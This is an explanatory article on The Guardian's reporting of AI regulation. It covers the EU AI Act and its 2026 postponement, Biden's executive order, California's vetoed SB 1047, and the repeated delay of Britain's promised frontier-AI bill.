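# The Guardian's Coverage of AI Regulation: the EU AI Act, US Policy, SB 1047 and the UK's Unwritten Bill

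## The newspaper and the laws it reported on

The Guardian is a centre-left British daily newspaper. John Edward Taylor founded it in Manchester in 1821 as The Manchester Guardian; it took its present name in 1959 and then moved to London. It has reported on the main attempts by governments to regulate artificial intelligence: the European Union's AI Act, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which President Donald Trump repealed, a California bill known as SB 1047, and a law that Britain's Labour party promised before the 2024 election. Only the EU AI Act is in force, and the EU has since postponed a good part of it. How The Guardian explained this retreat from regulation matters more for judging its coverage than its reports of any single vote.

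The Guardian belongs to Guardian Media Group, which belongs to the Scott Trust, a body that dates from 1936 and exists to protect the paper's financial and editorial independence. The trust became a limited company in 2008 but kept its name. It appoints the editor, currently Katharine Viner, with an instruction to continue on "the same lines and in the same spirit as heretofore", and otherwise its policy is to stay out of editorial decisions. The paper therefore has no rich owner whose interests might shape its coverage. This does not make it neutral, since the trust's stated purpose includes safeguarding the Guardian's liberal values as well as its freedom.

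The Guardian also has an American edition, Guardian US, which launched in 2011, is based in Manhattan and appears only online. It has its own editor, Betsy Reed, who took over after John Mulholland left in 2022. A fight in the California legislature is domestic politics for Guardian US but foreign news for the London newsroom, whose local story is the UK bill.

The Guardian publishes news, editorials and signed comment, and a charge of bias means something different for each. News articles are meant to report what happened and who said what. An editorial is unsigned and states the newspaper's own opinion, so "the Guardian argued" is strictly true only of an editorial. Signed comment gives the opinion of its author, who may be a staff columnist or an outsider with a stake in the question. News can also be biased through its framing, which includes what a story stresses, whom it quotes and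 what cause it names. The account of the Guardian's articles here is based on independent reports of them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed AI Act including quality of service requirements for "high-risk" AI systems*, an entry in a database of technology laws. That was a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, which partly explains why the Act's basic design regulates what people use AI for, with duties that grow with the harm a use could do.

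There are four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out. At the top are practices that the Act bans outright. The original list had eight:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
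- reading emotions in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places

A later amendment added a ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026.

Some of these bans are only partial. According to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the ban on predictive policing applies when the prediction is based solely on profiling a person or assessing their characteristics. Police may still use live biometric identification in narrowly defined cases, such as a targeted search for a missing person or the prevention of a terrorist attack, with limits on time and place and prior approval from a judge or an authority. Using the same software on recorded footage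 is allowed, but it counts as high-risk and needs judicial authorisation linked to a criminal offence.

Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems, which are those used where errors can harm safety or rights. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or helps to run critical infrastructure, along with certain systems in policing, migration control and the courts. The Act requires that the risks of such systems be assessed and reduced, that their use be logged, and that they be transparent, accurate and overseen by humans. People gain a right to complain about AI systems, and to an explanation of decisions that rest on a high-risk system and affect their rights. The high-risk rules allow businesses to use AI to hire people or lend money, but require them to document and check what they are doing. These duties create the costs, and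 the later argument over delay was about them.

The next category down, limited risk, mainly requires openness. For example, artificial or manipulated images, audio and video need a clear label. Most AI systems fall into the last group, minimal risk. SCL's *European Parliament agrees AI Act* (2024), a notice from a British society for technology law, gives spam filters as an example of a service under the lightest rules.

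A general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, fits badly into this scheme because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The Act therefore handles such models separately. Their makers must comply with EU copyright law and publish detailed summaries of the material they trained on. Makers of the more powerful models, those that could pose "systemic risks", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, and report incidents. This part of the Act most resembles the American and British measures, which were aimed at frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) from the start.

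Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, adopted it on 21 May. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

"In force" is slightly misleading, because almost nothing in the Act was binding on the day it entered into force. The bans took effect six months later, in February 2025. The rules for general-purpose models were due after twelve months, and most of the rest after twenty-four. The Parliament's release simplified the timetable by giving thirty-six months for high-risk systems. In the final regulation, that longer period covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, while the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus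 on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed that August date.

### Biden's executive order

An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Biden issued order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about six weeks before the EU deal. Much of the long order concerned studies, guidance and plans. For instance, officials were to draw up a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA and guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

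The binding part was section 4.2, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial supply for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports within 90 days from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". Each company had to keep the government informed of its training plans and how it protected training against sophisticated attackers; who held the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which amount to the model itself) and how it guarded them; and the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do dangerous things, along with its response to them.

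NIST, a federal standards agency, was to write guidance on how to run such tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether the model made it easier to make biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, could be used to influence events, or could copy itself or spread.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The thousandfold lower threshold for biology shows that the drafters were especially worried about biological risks. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

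Section 4.2 only created a duty to report, and set no standard that a model had to meet before release. A company whose tests went badly had to tell the government so, along with any steps it had taken. This was lighter than the EU's high-risk rules, but it covered what a developer was doing while a model was still in training, which those rules did not.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it fifty-ninth of seventy-eight items. The preamble criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. A better source for the administration's reasoning on AI is the follow-up order published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

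### SB 1047

California's bill imposed much stronger duties for the same models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used the federal figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but covered a model only if the computing power for its training also cost more than $100 million at market rates. The bill could also apply to someone who adapted a covered model, but only if they spent more than $10 million on the computing. A start-up that spent a few hundred thousand dollars building on someone else's model therefore did not count as a developer. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing figures but not the dollar figures, which would rise only with inflation.

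SB 1047 addressed "critical harm", which it defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other comparably serious harms, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. It did not cover biased hiring software, which the EU AI Act treats as a central case.

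Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to do three main things. The first was to protect the model against theft and misuse. The second was to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, halting training and every copy under its own control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The third was to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions in which it would shut the model down, publish a redacted version, and give the state's Attorney General the full one on request. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report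 a safety incident, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers to the authorities.

News summaries had the most trouble with the bill's liability provisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) said the Attorney General could hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill's text differed slightly in that it let the Attorney General sue over a violation of the bill's duties, so harm alone was not enough. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol and how faithfully the developer had followed it. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in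 training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, that is about $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages. The Attorney General could also seek a court order to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

The bill passed comfortably. The state Senate approved a first version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists the members by name. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9. Forty-one is a bare majority in the 80-seat chamber, so that count may date from before the last members voted, though this is a guess. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's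 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, noted the resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Trump revoked the Biden order less than four months after the veto, and neither of the American measures based on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold then remained.

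### The British promise

Britain's position changed with its government. On 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed his order, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech on AI that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He did not dismiss the danger, and in the same speech he announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. But the institute had no power to block a release, and it depended on companies agreeing to give it access.

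Labour took a different line into the 2024 election. Its manifesto, published that June while SB 1047 was halfway through the California legislature, promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The promised regulation, much like Wiener's bill, was aimed at very large developers and left everyone else alone. But the manifesto gave it only one sentence, which set no threshold for "most powerful" and did not specify what the companies would have to do or who would enforce it, so it is impossible to tell how close the duties would have been to those in SB 1047.

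Labour won the election on 4 July. The King's Speech, which sets out a British government's planned laws, followed two weeks later. It said that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it did not list an AI bill.

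## The case for binding rules and the case for lighter ones

After Newsom's veto, and with no AI bill in the King's Speech, companies building frontier models in the US and Britain had few duties beyond the ones they had set themselves. People disagree about how much that matters. Their reasoning is clearest in the debate over SB 1047, because many of the people and companies with a stake in the bill put their arguments in writing in August and September 2024.

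### Promises and penalties

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Scott Wiener accepted that the large AI companies had made "admirable commitments" to monitor and reduce the risks of their models. But he argued that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public". He said that, with Congress paralysed, the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Biden's executive order was still in force and imposed a duty to report, so this is true only if such a duty does not count as a restriction.

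There was some evidence that voluntary commitments fall short. Shortly before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, its government published 42 policies that it considered best practice for frontier AI companies. A researcher writing for the University of Cambridge described a quick review of the six biggest companies, which found that none met all the standards. Meta and Amazon got lower grades than the others, and no company met the standards on preparing for worst-case scenarios or on letting outsiders examine its training data. However, the government had only just published the list, so these gaps did not mean that companies had broken their promises.

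Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, gave stronger evidence in a letter to Newsom. It wrote that some developers still had no policy for managing catastrophic risk, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its policy or its test results. Anthropic already had such a policy, so a law requiring one would have burdened it less than rivals that had none. But its point about misleading the public also applied to its own promises.

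The bill's best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award-winning computer scientists. On 7 August, they wrote to California's leaders with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. It noted that companies would not need a licence or an agency's permission to train or release a model, would assess their own risks, and would not be strictly liable (liable even without fault) for a catastrophe. Amendments later in August made the bill milder still. According to Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, they removed a planned state regulator and replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government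 with a civil one.

The case for acting early rests on forecasts. Bengio and colleagues thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years, while Anthropic thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. Anthropic cited its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts but gave no results that outsiders could check.

Some investors had dismissed these dangers as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues replied that, if so, companies should not mind taking responsibility for preventing them. This reply does not quite work, because a company has to pay for audits and lawyers whether or not the danger is real. Their better argument is that if the risks turn out to be imaginary, a few very rich companies will have taken some unnecessary precautions, but if the risks are real and nobody has prepared, the result could be a disaster. That argument depends on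 the precautions being cheap, which the bill's opponents denied.

### Rules that miss their target

Newsom agreed with Wiener more than his veto suggests. He rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, or that California had no business regulating AI's national security risks. He wrote that even a California-only law might be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

Newsom objected to selecting models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill also took no account of how people used a large model, such as whether they relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

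Wiener complained that these criticisms faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, but they can both be true. If size is a poor measure of danger, a law based on size will miss some dangerous small models and burden some harmless large ones. The bill would also have been hard to correct on this point, because no agency could have lowered the minimum training cost to cover a cheap but dangerous model.

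Newsom's alternative, judging a system by its use, is hard to apply to general-purpose models. A developer cannot know in advance what millions of customers will do with a model, and someone planning an attack will not declare a high-risk use. Training cost is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. Whether a model can help make a biological weapon depends on its abilities and hardly at all on the setting in which a company sells it. The EU AI Act regulates both uses and models.

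The complaint about basic functions was probably overstated. The newsletter thezvi, in a line-by-line response to the veto message, said the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. The bill required more than that, but its duties applied to the model as a whole, so a company would not have needed to clear each ordinary use of a chatbot.

Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. That is an appeal to authority. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democratic members of Congress from California, had already made a more precise objection, telling the Assembly's speaker that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations a company would need in order to comply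 were still badly underdeveloped (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). A duty to take reasonable care is hard to apply when experts do not agree on which tests show that a model is safe. Anthropic accepted that the science was immature but argued that a law that takes a company's safety plan into account when assessing liability gives companies a reason to improve it.

OpenAI mainly objected that the federal government, rather than the states, should make the rules. In its letter to Wiener on 21 August, the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely. But it argued that federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, that states would compete with them for a small pool of specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the US against China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB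 1047* (2024) likewise called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts.

There were few federal rules to duplicate. The federal measures that OpenAI listed were voluntary commitments, bills that Congress had not passed, and Biden's short-lived executive order. Bengio and colleagues agreed that federal rules would be better in a perfect world, but they considered Congress gridlocked. Wiener pointed out, in Brice's report, that California had already had to act alone on data privacy. The worry about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, but it is an argument for a federal law, and Congress showed no sign of passing one.

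OpenAI also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state. Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would cover any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. His reply addresses the threat to move but not the threat to withhold models. Bengio and colleagues thought it absurd that a large company would withhold its models and give up the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety testing. They were probably right, but the veto left their prediction untested.

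Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and a San Francisco Democrat, was more worried about small developers. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and, in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), "more harmful than helpful" to the goal of California leading in AI while protecting consumers. After the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and universities, rather than big tech, to dominate. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had also opposed the bill, writing that it would harm smaller developers already at a disadvantage. Bengio (2024) replied to Li in an article describing the bill as a "light touch and measured first step".

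The bill's spending thresholds excluded small developers, so the objection is wrong about direct costs. Lofgren and Eshoo made a version of it that is harder to answer. Small companies and universities often build on models that larger companies publish for anyone to download. Because companies can't control what others do with the models they publish, the bill might have led large developers to keep their models private. Small developers could then have lost access to those models even though the law didn't apply to them. Exempting downloaded copies from the shutdown duty only partly addressed this concern, because developers would still have had to judge a model's risk before releasing it.

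Lofgren and Eshoo also doubted that the bill would stop people who wanted to build weapons, because someone in another state could publish a modified model and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools for making such weapons. Those controls are a sensible precaution against biological attacks, but they would do nothing about the cyberattacks that SB 1047 also covered.

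Other opponents wanted the law to deal only with people who misuse AI. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a joint letter from groups across the political spectrum, said the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Punishing the attacker is the normal approach to most crimes, but it is a poor remedy after an attack with mass casualties. Anthropic answered that precautions by the developer can greatly reduce misuse.

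### Anthropic's middle position

Anthropic had offered to support SB 1047 only if the legislature amended it. The August amendments left the bill about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested, and the company now thought that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. In its letter, the company said that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

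Anthropic most liked that companies would have to adopt a safety policy and be honest about it, but could choose the details themselves. It disliked enforcement before any harm had occurred, and was wary of the binding requirements a state agency could set for auditors and of the Attorney General's power to seek court orders. It also thought the deadline for reporting incidents was too short and the protection for whistleblowers too broad. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, strongly endorsed the whistleblower rules because employees of some AI companies had described development there as reckless.

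A central question in the dispute is whether the state should be able to enforce the law before harm occurs. Wiener and Newsom both said that the state should act before a catastrophe, and a law that it can enforce only afterwards seems to defeat that purpose. Anthropic argued that the prospect of liability changes what companies do in advance. This works for harms that a company can pay for, but a large enough disaster would cost more than any company owns, and beyond that point greater liability adds no deterrence. Anthropic's argument is therefore weakest for the harms that SB 1047 addressed.

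Anthropic attributed much of the disagreement among experts to the speed of progress, which makes rules urgent but also makes detailed ones go out of date. It proposed requiring a safety process without specifying its contents, then moving to stricter, aviation-style rules once the field had matured, perhaps in two or three years. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next bill on frontier models. It still preferred federal regulation but wrote that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached agreement.

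A later press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office lists SB 53 as the first of the country's AI safety laws. In the same release, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked the leading AI companies to agree among themselves on the pace of development. The request is surprising because Wiener had said that voluntary commitments rarely work, but the lawmakers wanted third parties to verify the agreement and said it would not replace legislation.

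### Extreme risks and present harms

Some critics thought the debate focused on the wrong harms. Software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan can discriminate against people now, and SB 1047 would not have helped them. The same complaint had come up at the Bletchley Park summit a year earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), a joint statement by civil-society groups and experts at the summit, called on governments to prioritise well-established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models. *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from the British campaign group Connected by Data, described an open letter that the group had organised with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. The letter had more than 100 signatories and asked for communities and workers to have a voice at the summit.

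In California, Lofgren and Eshoo said that SB 1047 put speculative misuse of AI ahead of misuse that was already happening, such as scams and non-consensual pornography. They were right about the bill's priorities, since its definition of critical harm was not written to cover either of these.

It is less clear that attention to extreme risks takes attention away from present harms. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the 30 days before the veto, so the California legislature evidently found time for both. The EU AI Act also covers both. Legislators might have done more about present harms if they had not spent months on SB 1047, but nobody can know. Still, the two kinds of law are compatible, and the critics at Bletchley wanted binding rules as much as Wiener did.

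A company can also use present harms to argue against regulating its most advanced systems, just as it can use distant harms to draw attention away from its current products. OpenAI's letter opposed a state law on frontier models while recommending that states deal with hiring bias and deepfakes.

### The Guardian and Bletchley Park

The Bletchley summit was an obvious occasion for a British newspaper to take a side. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak had said he wanted the UK to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Shortly before the summit, he noted that only the developers of frontier models were testing them, and that even they did not fully understand the technology. Wiener argued for SB 1047 from much the same premise, but Sunak concluded that the UK should not legislate soon.

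Connected by Data's newsletter lists Guardian pieces from the weeks around the summit, and several headlines are critical. One says that Sunak's AI plan "has no teeth" and that big technology companies are ready to exploit this, which fits the case for binding rules. Another, "How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business", is closer to the argument about distraction. Other headlines report other people's views, and The Guardian did not endorse those views by printing them. In one, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, compares the alarm about AI to the "moral panic" over video games in the 1980s. Another contains the warning that "It's not clear we can control it".

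The headlines show that The Guardian gave space to critics who thought Sunak's approach too weak and to critics who thought it too concerned with extreme risks, but they do not establish which view, if either, the newspaper's editorials supported. Connected by Data lists the Guardian pieces by headline alone and does not identify any as an editorial, so even the critical ones may be signed comment or news analysis. Its selection may also lean towards criticism of the summit, since it had helped to organise the open letter.

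## Why governments retreated, and how the Guardian explained it

Between 2024 and 2026, Britain failed to produce its promised bill, the EU postponed the most expensive part of its Act, and in the US, Newsom vetoed one of the two main American measures and Trump repealed the other. One popular explanation for all of this is that governments gave in to pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. The Guardian gave an early version of this explanation in its reporting on the British bill, and other outlets repeated it.

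Governments were clearly under pressure. Companies lobbied in public, and at a summit in Paris in February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation". It is much harder to show that the pressure changed a decision, because a government may have had its own reasons for making it.

### Britain's missing bill

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. According to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025), the bill's main purpose was to turn a 2023 agreement, in which nine companies said they would let governments test their frontier models before release, into a legal duty.

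In February 2025 The Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer to stay in line with the Trump administration. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that one of these sources, a senior Labour figure, said the government still had "no hard proposals" for what the law would contain. Another suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers were reluctant to introduce it in case it made Britain less attractive to AI companies.

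These two accounts are hard to reconcile. If a bill was ready in December and ministers then held it back, something probably changed their minds, and Trump's return to office is an obvious candidate. If there were no firm proposals, ministers had little to hold back, and the delay might have been ordinary slowness. Both sources could be right if officials had drafted a text that ministers never agreed on. Even then, the reason the second source gave was concern about investment, which a British government could have had whoever was president.

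The official record for the same month supports the first source. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told MPs on 11 February that there was "no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025), shows the Labour MP Jon Pearce asking whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order had affected the drafting. Vallance replied that there was no bill yet and that the AI Safety Institute was carrying on as before, without saying whether the repeal had made a difference. Later in the hearing he said it would be "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely bespoke rules, and that Britain was looking for ways to harmonise with both the EU and the US. That aim is a reason for Britain to wait for US policy even without US pressure.

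Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, told The Guardian that she had thought the bill was "coming soon". She said the committee had asked Vallance whether its absence was a response to criticism of Europe's approach from Vance and Elon Musk. She was asking the same question as the newspaper, so her remarks are not independent evidence for its explanation. The department's reply, as Jackson quotes it, repeated the government's "ambition to bring forward AI legislation" and promised a consultation, but did not mention Trump. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, said more bluntly that the government was "siding instead with the US and Big Tech", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), but he also had an AI bill of his own to promote.

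Unnamed sources are better evidence for a date than for a motive, because readers can check a date later. Anyone could confirm that the bill had not appeared by the summer of 2025, but not why. Readers cannot tell whether a source was present when ministers decided, or hoped that an embarrassing story would force them to publish the bill. The Guardian's editors may know, but they cannot say without exposing the source. Even an honest insider may know only the reason a minister chose to give. Other outlets that carried the story add no evidence, since they were all repeating the same article. The February report is good evidence that some people in the governing party blamed Washington for the delay, or wanted the public to, but weaker evidence that Washington was the cause.

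Some circumstantial evidence supports them. Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and in the same month the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. But in January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the government had published an AI plan that put innovation first and made little mention of safety. Trump had won the election by then, so the plan does not rule out his influence, but it suggests that Labour's own hopes for economic growth were also moving it away from regulation.

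The Guardian's next report, in June 2025, gave a different reason. According to Tech Monitor, it quoted Kyle and said that ministers had postponed the bill by at least another year to write a wider one covering copyright as well as safety. The government was then in a dispute with the House of Lords over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and newspapers have their own interest in that question. A government source told The Guardian that the wider bill could be a "vehicle" for resolving the dispute. This may have been the real reason for the delay, or a convenient one for ministers who did not want to annoy Washington.

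The wider bill never appeared either. Sources had correctly told The Guardian to expect the next King's Speech in about May 2026, but by then the plan for the bill had changed. Liz Kendall, who replaced Kyle in September 2025, told MPs that December that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session, according to Hersey's *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (2025). At the same hearing, she named growth as her first priority, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025) records. *December AI policy update* (2025), from the public relations institute CIPR, credits Politico with first reporting that the bill was very unlikely.

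*The King's Speech 2026* (UK Government, 2026) contains no AI bill, but it includes a cyber security bill and a Regulating for Growth Bill, which is meant to reduce "the burden of unnecessary regulation". *UK outlines cyber & AI regulatory overhaul in King's Speech* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the Regulating for Growth Bill also covers AI. Within two years, the government had gone from promising new duties for AI companies to promising fewer regulatory burdens on business.

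### What ministers later said openly

Better evidence of American influence came in December 2026, when Jonathan Reynolds, business secretary under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI. Speaking on the record to the BBC, he said the difficulty would come if Britain legislated and, as a result, "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, adds that The Guardian had reported officials' related fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

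In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, the AI minister said the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access (Narayan, 2026). Because that access is voluntary, a law making testing compulsory might lead to less testing if developers responded by keeping their models out of Britain. Ministers could reach this conclusion without a threat from anyone.

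The fear has some basis. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. Smith blames regulation. But the gap between Britain, which has no AI act, and the EU, which has a long one, is only four percentage points, so the figures do not suggest that a short British bill would have cut the country off from new models.

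MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, and listed the lack of legal powers to demand that access among ten gaps in the British system. If companies can withdraw their cooperation whenever they like, the government already has the problem that Reynolds was worried about. Neither side knows whether the companies would obey a law requiring access or leave.

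The government was also less timid than Reynolds's remarks suggest. In October 2026 it proposed an amendment to its cyber security bill. As Smith reads it, the amendment would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise them if they refused, provided that critical services such as energy companies rely on those models. A government that was only deferring to Washington would probably not have proposed this. Narayan's position was unclear. He refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), but days later said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

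Reynolds was speaking almost two years after The Guardian's first report, and for a different prime minister, so he cannot confirm what ministers were thinking in February 2025, but his remarks make the report more believable. The Guardian was probably right that Washington mattered. However, fear of losing models and investment, and reluctance to be the only country with such rules, explain the delay at least as well as a wish to please Trump. The government's files for the winter of 2024–25 could settle the question. The Guardian's sources were right if the files contain a finished bill and a later note shelving it because of the new administration, and Vallance's account was right if they contain only lists of options. Such files normally become public after about twenty years.

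### The EU's postponement

In July 2025, as large technology companies asked for a delay to the AI Act, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Lewis Silkin (2025) quoted him in a client update and took the statement as a sign that the EU was holding firm despite the "Trump effect".

By November the Commission was planning a delay. Nolan (2025), in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*, described a draft of the proposal that the Financial Times had obtained. Companies already using high-risk systems would get a one-year grace period, and fines for breaking the transparency rules would not start until August 2027. An unnamed senior EU official also told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the Act. The Commission said it remained "fully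 behind the AI Act" and had taken no formal decision.

The leaked draft is stronger evidence than anything The Guardian had for the British delay, because people could compare it with the proposal the Commission published on 19 November. But it shows only what the Commission planned. For the motive, the Financial Times also relied on an unnamed source, and "engaging" could mean anything from explaining the changes to negotiating them.

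The proposal became the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It delayed duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and border control from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys from August 2027 to August 2028.

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for instance, but does not specify how accurate or how to measure it. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such requirements into specifications, and the law presumes that a company that follows those specifications has complied. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires and hope that the regulator agrees. This problem is real and would have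 existed even if Trump had lost the election.

The late standards do not fully explain what the Commission did. Standards take years to write, so in July the Commission must have known roughly how far behind they were, and it still ruled out a pause. In the following months the lobbying continued and the Commission began a wider campaign to simplify its digital laws. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* mentions pressure from the US, but also warnings from European governments and companies that strict rules were holding the EU back. Shortly before legislators agreed the delay, the heads of companies including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral warned publicly that regulation might leave Europe unable to compete. An explanation that mentions only Silicon Valley and the White House leaves out these European companies, which European politicians have most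 reason to listen to.

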